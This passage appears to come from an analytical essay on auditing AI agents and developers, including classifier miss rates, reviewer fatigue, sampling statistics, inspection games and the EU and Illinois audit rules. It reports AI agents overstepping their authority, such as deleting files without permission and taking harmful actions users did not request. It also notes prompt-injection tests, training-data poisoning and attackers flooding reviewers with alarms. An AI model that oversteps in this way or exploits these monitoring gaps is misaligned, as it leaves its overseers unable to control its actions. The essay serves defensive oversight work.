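| Data leak missed | 5.7% | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside |
| Dangerous command missed | 11% | 1,053 commands planted in a study of paid testers |
| Attack missed | 7% | artificial attacks designed to find weaknesses |
| Overreach missed | 81% | 142 actions in the ambiguous tasks |

The first row measures f and the others measure 1 − t, but t has no single value because it depends on which violations occur. The 17 per cent miss rate comes closest to everyday use, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Those actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes violations that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

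The ambiguous tasks placed things the model was allowed to change next to similar things it was not allowed to change. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 overreaching actions and 22 of the 111 permitted ones. BestHub's separate figures for actions subject to the classifier imply that about 51 of the 115 overreaching actions that auto mode missed never reached the classifier, so a more accurate one could not have caught them.

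Anthropic also compared the classifier with human reviewers by planting violations. Partway through a coding session, the prompt shown to each of 1,053 paid testers changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so people protecting their own projects might do better. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they were just as low at the start.

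Measurements of how often models misbehave in real use need the same care. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rate among all sessions is probably far lower. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

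Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports that about 10 per cent of its sessions include a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier that blocks actions works. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Without knowing the number of actions per session, we can't tell whether the figure reflects many violations or none.

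### When alarms outnumber reviewers

Suppose a model carries out 1 million actions, 100 of them violations. A monitor flags 90 per cent of the violations (t = 0.9) and 0.5 per cent of the other actions (f = 0.005). The monitor raises 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms are correct.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens after it. In auto mode, the model receives the reason for the block and tries another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session would average 20 false blocks after about 5,000 checked actions, so false alarms cause little disruption until a session becomes very long.

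If people must review every alarm, the monitor with the higher detection rate may be the worse choice. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 alarms. The monitor in the example raises about 5,090, and a random 1,000 of those include about 18 real violations. Another monitor, with t = 0.7 and f = 0.05 per cent, raises about 570 alarms, of which 70 are real violations. The reviewers can check them all and find nearly four times as many violations.

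That calculation assumes reviewers stay equally attentive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire, and finds that sending them too many cases can reduce safety. It also considers attackers who exploit this by flooding reviewers with requests. If reviewers made errors at the same rates as the paid testers, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of approving a dangerous command that arrived after 50 harmless ones, compared with 83 per cent early in the session.

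### What a clean sample proves

A developer may also want to estimate how often its model misbehaves. The simplest method is to check a random sample of its actions. If violations occur at rate q and a check always recognises them, n independent checks find nothing with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

For 3,000 checks, this probability falls to 5 per cent when q is about 0.1 per cent. So if 3,000 checks find no violations, we can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For n checks, the limit is roughly 3/n, or 3/(n × t) if the checks recognise only a share t of violations.

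An upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the violation rate still allows 1,000 violations in a million actions. If there are 100, a sample of 3,000 actions has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 checks with no violations found. The result applies only to the kind of use sampled, so a new group of users or a new version of the model requires a new sample.

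The same arithmetic applies to a single long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a text with 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reader who checks 5 at random. The text passes 76 per cent of the time. If the reader thought that 9 texts in 10 were free of errors, and that the rest had 2 false claims each, a pass raises their confidence that this text is free of errors only from 90 to about 92 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, the reader would need to check 31 of the 40 claims.

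Mistakes by the person checking further raise the number of checks needed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers an organiser who checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, choosing one at random each time and checking it correctly 90 per cent of the time. The organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to accept the schedule. If only one requirement is broken, each check has a 0.9 per cent chance of exposing the fault. Checking each requirement once would take less work, but would miss that fault 10 per cent of the time.

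Repeating a test does not always add independent evidence. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file are meant to take control of a model. Each scenario was tested ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4 per cent for each model. But ten attempts at one scenario are likely to have similar results. If they always had the same result, there would be only 72 separate tests, and the limit would be about 4 per cent.

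The evaluation provides little evidence of how much the classifier itself contributes, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks unaided. With approval checks switched off, attacks on these models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average.

### Checks guided by the model's confidence

Random checks mostly cover correct cases. Inspectors could instead ask the model how confident it is in each case and check those with the lowest reported confidence. This works if low confidence is more common among violations than among correct actions.

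Suppose half of the 100 violations are among the 50,000 actions with the lowest confidence. Checking 3,000 of those finds 3 violations on average, while checking 3,000 chosen at random from the full million finds 0.3. If confidence is unrelated to violations, both methods find 0.3 on average, but only the random sample gives an estimate for the whole million. If violations are more common where the model is confident, checking low-confidence actions finds fewer violations than random sampling and is also worse for estimating the total.

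Which case applies seems to depend on the task. *Does confidence gating work?* examined 2,004 decisions by two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Confidence helped identify errors in structured question answering but was of little use in software engineering. Both models are old as of late 2026, so the result may not hold for current ones.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) gives another reason for caution about programming. Agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished code changes for 100 tasks and predicted a 73 per cent success rate on average, but the true rate was 35 per cent. Inspectors can still use overconfident estimates to find the least certain cases, provided the estimates rank the cases correctly. But a rule such as "review everything below 70 per cent" is unreliable because it depends on the percentages being accurate.

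A model's confidence also doesn't measure whether it has exceeded its authority. Anthropic describes overeager actions as ones that look like reasonable problem-solving. A model can be right that deleting a file will fix an error without having permission to delete it.

Random checks work without any assumption about confidence. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses them as a baseline for a developer who wants unchecked wrong decisions to make up at most a share α of all decisions. Checking each decision with probability 1 − α achieves this on average, even if every decision is wrong. But with a limit of 5 per cent, this means checking 95 per cent of all decisions. The paper's own methods use confidence to choose which decisions to check, aiming to stay within the limit with fewer checks.

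An inspector can also combine the two approaches. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and draws a random sample from each. In the example, an inspector could check 2,000 of the 50,000 least certain actions and 1,000 of the remaining 950,000. These checks would find about 2 violations instead of 0.3, and weighting each group's results by its size would give an unbiased estimate of the violation rate across all million actions. The estimate would still be rough because the inspector checks so few actions outside the low-confidence group.

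### Dividing inspectors between targets

An inspector who faces an attacker has to consider how the attacker will react to the checks. Kim and colleagues propose using Stackelberg security games. In these games, a defender commits to a random allocation of limited resources, and an attacker, who can observe the probabilities, chooses one target. Airport police in Los Angeles, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals have used such models to plan patrols.

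Suppose an attacker can misuse a model on medical or coding requests. The attacker must have something to lose for a penalty to work, such as a contractor who corrupts training data. A successful attack gains the attacker 20 in medicine and 10 in coding, and the penalty is 50 in either field. Of every 200 cases, 100 are medical and 100 are coding, and reviewers can examine 50 in total.

| Allocation | Medical cases checked | Coding cases checked | Attack on medicine brings | Attack on coding brings |
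|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Best against an attacker | 35% | 15% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Enough to deter both | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The last allocation needs 60 checks, ten more than the reviewers can manage. Doubling the penalty to 100 would cut this to 30 checks. As in the earlier examples with commitment, a larger penalty allows fewer inspections without bringing violations back.

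Kim and colleagues also treat the model's ordinary failures as if an attacker caused them. This is a cautious assumption, but it can waste reviewers' time, because ordinary failures don't move to wherever inspection is weakest. Suppose 1 medical answer in 1,000 contains an error that does 100 units of harm, and 1 coding answer in 100 contains an error that does 5. Checking an answer then prevents an average of 0.1 units of harm in medicine and 0.05 in coding. If nobody is attacking the system, reviewers should spend nearly all their time on medicine and only enough on coding to notice if its error rate changes.

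Random checks for corrupted training data work better when more of the data is corrupted. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of the human preference data used in training can noticeably shift a model's outputs. At 1 per cent, a random check of 300 items has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad item, which reviewers must then be able to recognise. Attacks on the much larger text collections used earlier in training can succeed with about 250 corrupted documents. In a collection of 100 million, a random check of a million documents would include about 2 or 3 of them. Inspectors then need some other clue, such as where a document came from.

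Kim and colleagues report no experiments in their proposal. They acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate and change as models change, and that an AI system, unlike an airport with its terminals, has no fixed list of targets.

### Companies that redesign a violation

A company caught in a violation may be able to change it slightly and start again. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can respond to a sanction by paying for a redesign. The regulator must then detect the modified violation afresh. When sanctions are limited, the firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognises it, or keep redesigning.

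A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the three outcomes arise. A violation earns the company 10 a month until the regulator recognises it, when the company pays a penalty of 40. A redesign costs 20. If the regulator recognises a violation with probability d each month, the violation lasts 1/d months on average and earns 10/d. The company violates at all only if 10/d exceeds 40, and redesigns only if 10/d exceeds 60.

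| Monthly chance of recognition | What the company does | Harm | Cases the regulator handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | keeps redesigning | every month | 0.6 a year |
| 10% | keeps redesigning | every month | 1.2 a year |
| 20% | stops after one penalty | 5 months on average | 1 in total |
| 30% | complies | none | none |

Doubling the chance of recognition from 5 to 10 per cent doubles the regulator's workload and prevents no harm. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. Investment in monitoring reduces harm only once it raises the chance of recognition above a threshold, about 17 per cent in the example. The threshold rises if the company can also use AI to redesign more cheaply. If a redesign costs 5 instead of 20, a company facing a 20 per cent chance of recognition will keep redesigning.

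A larger penalty helps here because the regulator has already committed to a detection rate. If that rate is 20 per cent, raising the penalty from 40 to 80 leads the company to comply.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies the idea to firms whose pricing software can produce the same high prices in new ways. It distinguishes detecting a suspicious pattern from learning to recognise it as a violation, which takes an agency time. Scanning more data helps little if each new pattern still takes a year to investigate. AI flags can make the problem worse. Jin and colleagues find that when flagged cases need human review and reviewers are scarce, the false-positive rate matters as much as the number of violations detected.

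### Paying auditors for vigilance

Governments may also leave inspection to private auditors, whose work is hard for outsiders to judge. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models auditors who can invest in high-quality tests or offer cheap ones that detect nothing. In the model, AI companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

The companies are racing for a market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains. In earlier work on this race, The Anh Han and colleagues found a range of risks in which companies learn to be unsafe even though they would collectively do better if they were all safe. If skipping safety work makes them 1.5 times as fast, this range is a disaster risk of about 33 to 78 per cent. Within it, a good auditor can change the outcome by catching unsafe companies and slowing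 them down. The penalty is lost time in the race, so it grows with the value of winning.

In this model, paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch does not encourage them to use high-quality tests. Suppose these tests cost an auditor 1 more than cheap ones. If a company sees that its auditor uses high-quality tests, it behaves safely, so the auditor catches nobody and loses 1. If it sees that the auditor uses cheap tests, it behaves unsafely, but the auditor notices nothing and breaks even. Auditors therefore do best to use cheap tests, however large the reward for a catch.

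Bova et al. recommend "Vigilant Incentives" instead. The government pays the auditor unless evidence emerges that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. If the payment is 5 and 30 per cent of missed violations come to light, a poor auditor earns 3.5 on average. A good auditor earns 4, because its companies are safe and there is nothing to miss, but good auditing costs it an extra 1. In this simplified example, good auditing is more profitable when the payment times the chance of exposure exceeds 1. If only 10 per cent of misses came to light, the payment would have to exceed 10.

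Companies in this model can see the auditor's quality before they act, so the model avoids the verifier's dilemma, in which no system of payments can keep inspectors checking when all work is correct. An auditor who cuts corners causes violations, some of which come to light later. If the companies couldn't tell that the auditor was cutting corners, the auditor would cause no violations and collect the full payment. Vigilant payments therefore work only if companies can tell good audits from bad ones and the government can discover failures independently of the auditors.

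The model's main results come from markets of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The incentives help less when there are only about 10 companies, which is closer to the market for the most advanced AI models. When the risk of disaster in the model is low, effective auditors also slow down companies that society would prefer to move fast.

### Penalties and audit duties in current law

The European Union relies on large fines and discretionary inspections. Article 101 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, using independent experts if necessary, but the Act sets no minimum number of evaluations.

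According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's new law, Senate Bill 315, copies New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Of the three state laws on advanced AI, in Illinois, New York and California, only Illinois's requires independent audits. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

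| | EU AI Act | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Inspection | when the Commission decides | every year |
| Who chooses the inspector | the Commission | the developer |
| Who pays the inspector | the public | the developer |

Suppose a company with a turnover of $10 billion saves $20 million by ignoring a safety requirement. The largest EU fine would be $300 million, so about a 7 per cent chance of being caught and fined the full amount would be enough to deter it. In Illinois, the company would pay only $1 million in penalties even if it were certain to be caught, so it would still gain by breaking the rule unless it suffered other losses. Deterrence there has to come mainly from those losses, such as damage to its reputation or the loss of customers.

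The Illinois law requires an audit every year, so inspections continue even if every company complies. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists failing to obtain an audit among the violations that can lead to a penalty. A company could still save money by skipping an audit that costs more than $1 million, if we again ignore the effect on its reputation. The European Commission, by contrast, has discretion to inspect less as it finds fewer violations, which is how the inspection paradox begins.

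Another difference is that Illinois auditors depend on the companies they inspect for income, while the Commission's staff do not. However, Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) notes that the law includes standards to keep auditors free of financial conflicts of interest. Suppose an auditor expects to earn 20 from a client over the coming years and would lose this by reporting a violation. If the auditor stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that the violation comes to light anyway and the auditor loses 100 through damage to its reputation. The expected loss from staying silent is therefore 10, compared with 20 from reporting. Illinois could change this incentive by letting the state choose the auditor, or by withholding part of the fee until enough time had passed for missed violations to emerge.

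An audit's scope also affects how much it can find. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. The developer writes this framework and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), can change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects strict audits therefore has some reason to promise less in its framework. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for wider audits, in which outsiders with access to confidential information also examine security, safety decisions and the use of unreleased models inside the company.

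In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the code requires a signatory to assign responsibility for assessing its own risk controls and to report the results to its board. The code places no direct duty on an outside auditor. An internal auditor can see more than most outsiders, but the company still pays the auditor. According to Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and that they can count on "increased trust". If that trust means fewer checks, signing becomes more attractive to companies whether or not they intend to comply.

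Annual audits may also be too infrequent to keep up with new models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases occur about every 110 days, so a company could release three models between audits. They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest and findings about who can approve or stop a release to last longest. A yearly audit is therefore better suited to a company's procedures than to its latest model, which needs checks for as long as people use it.
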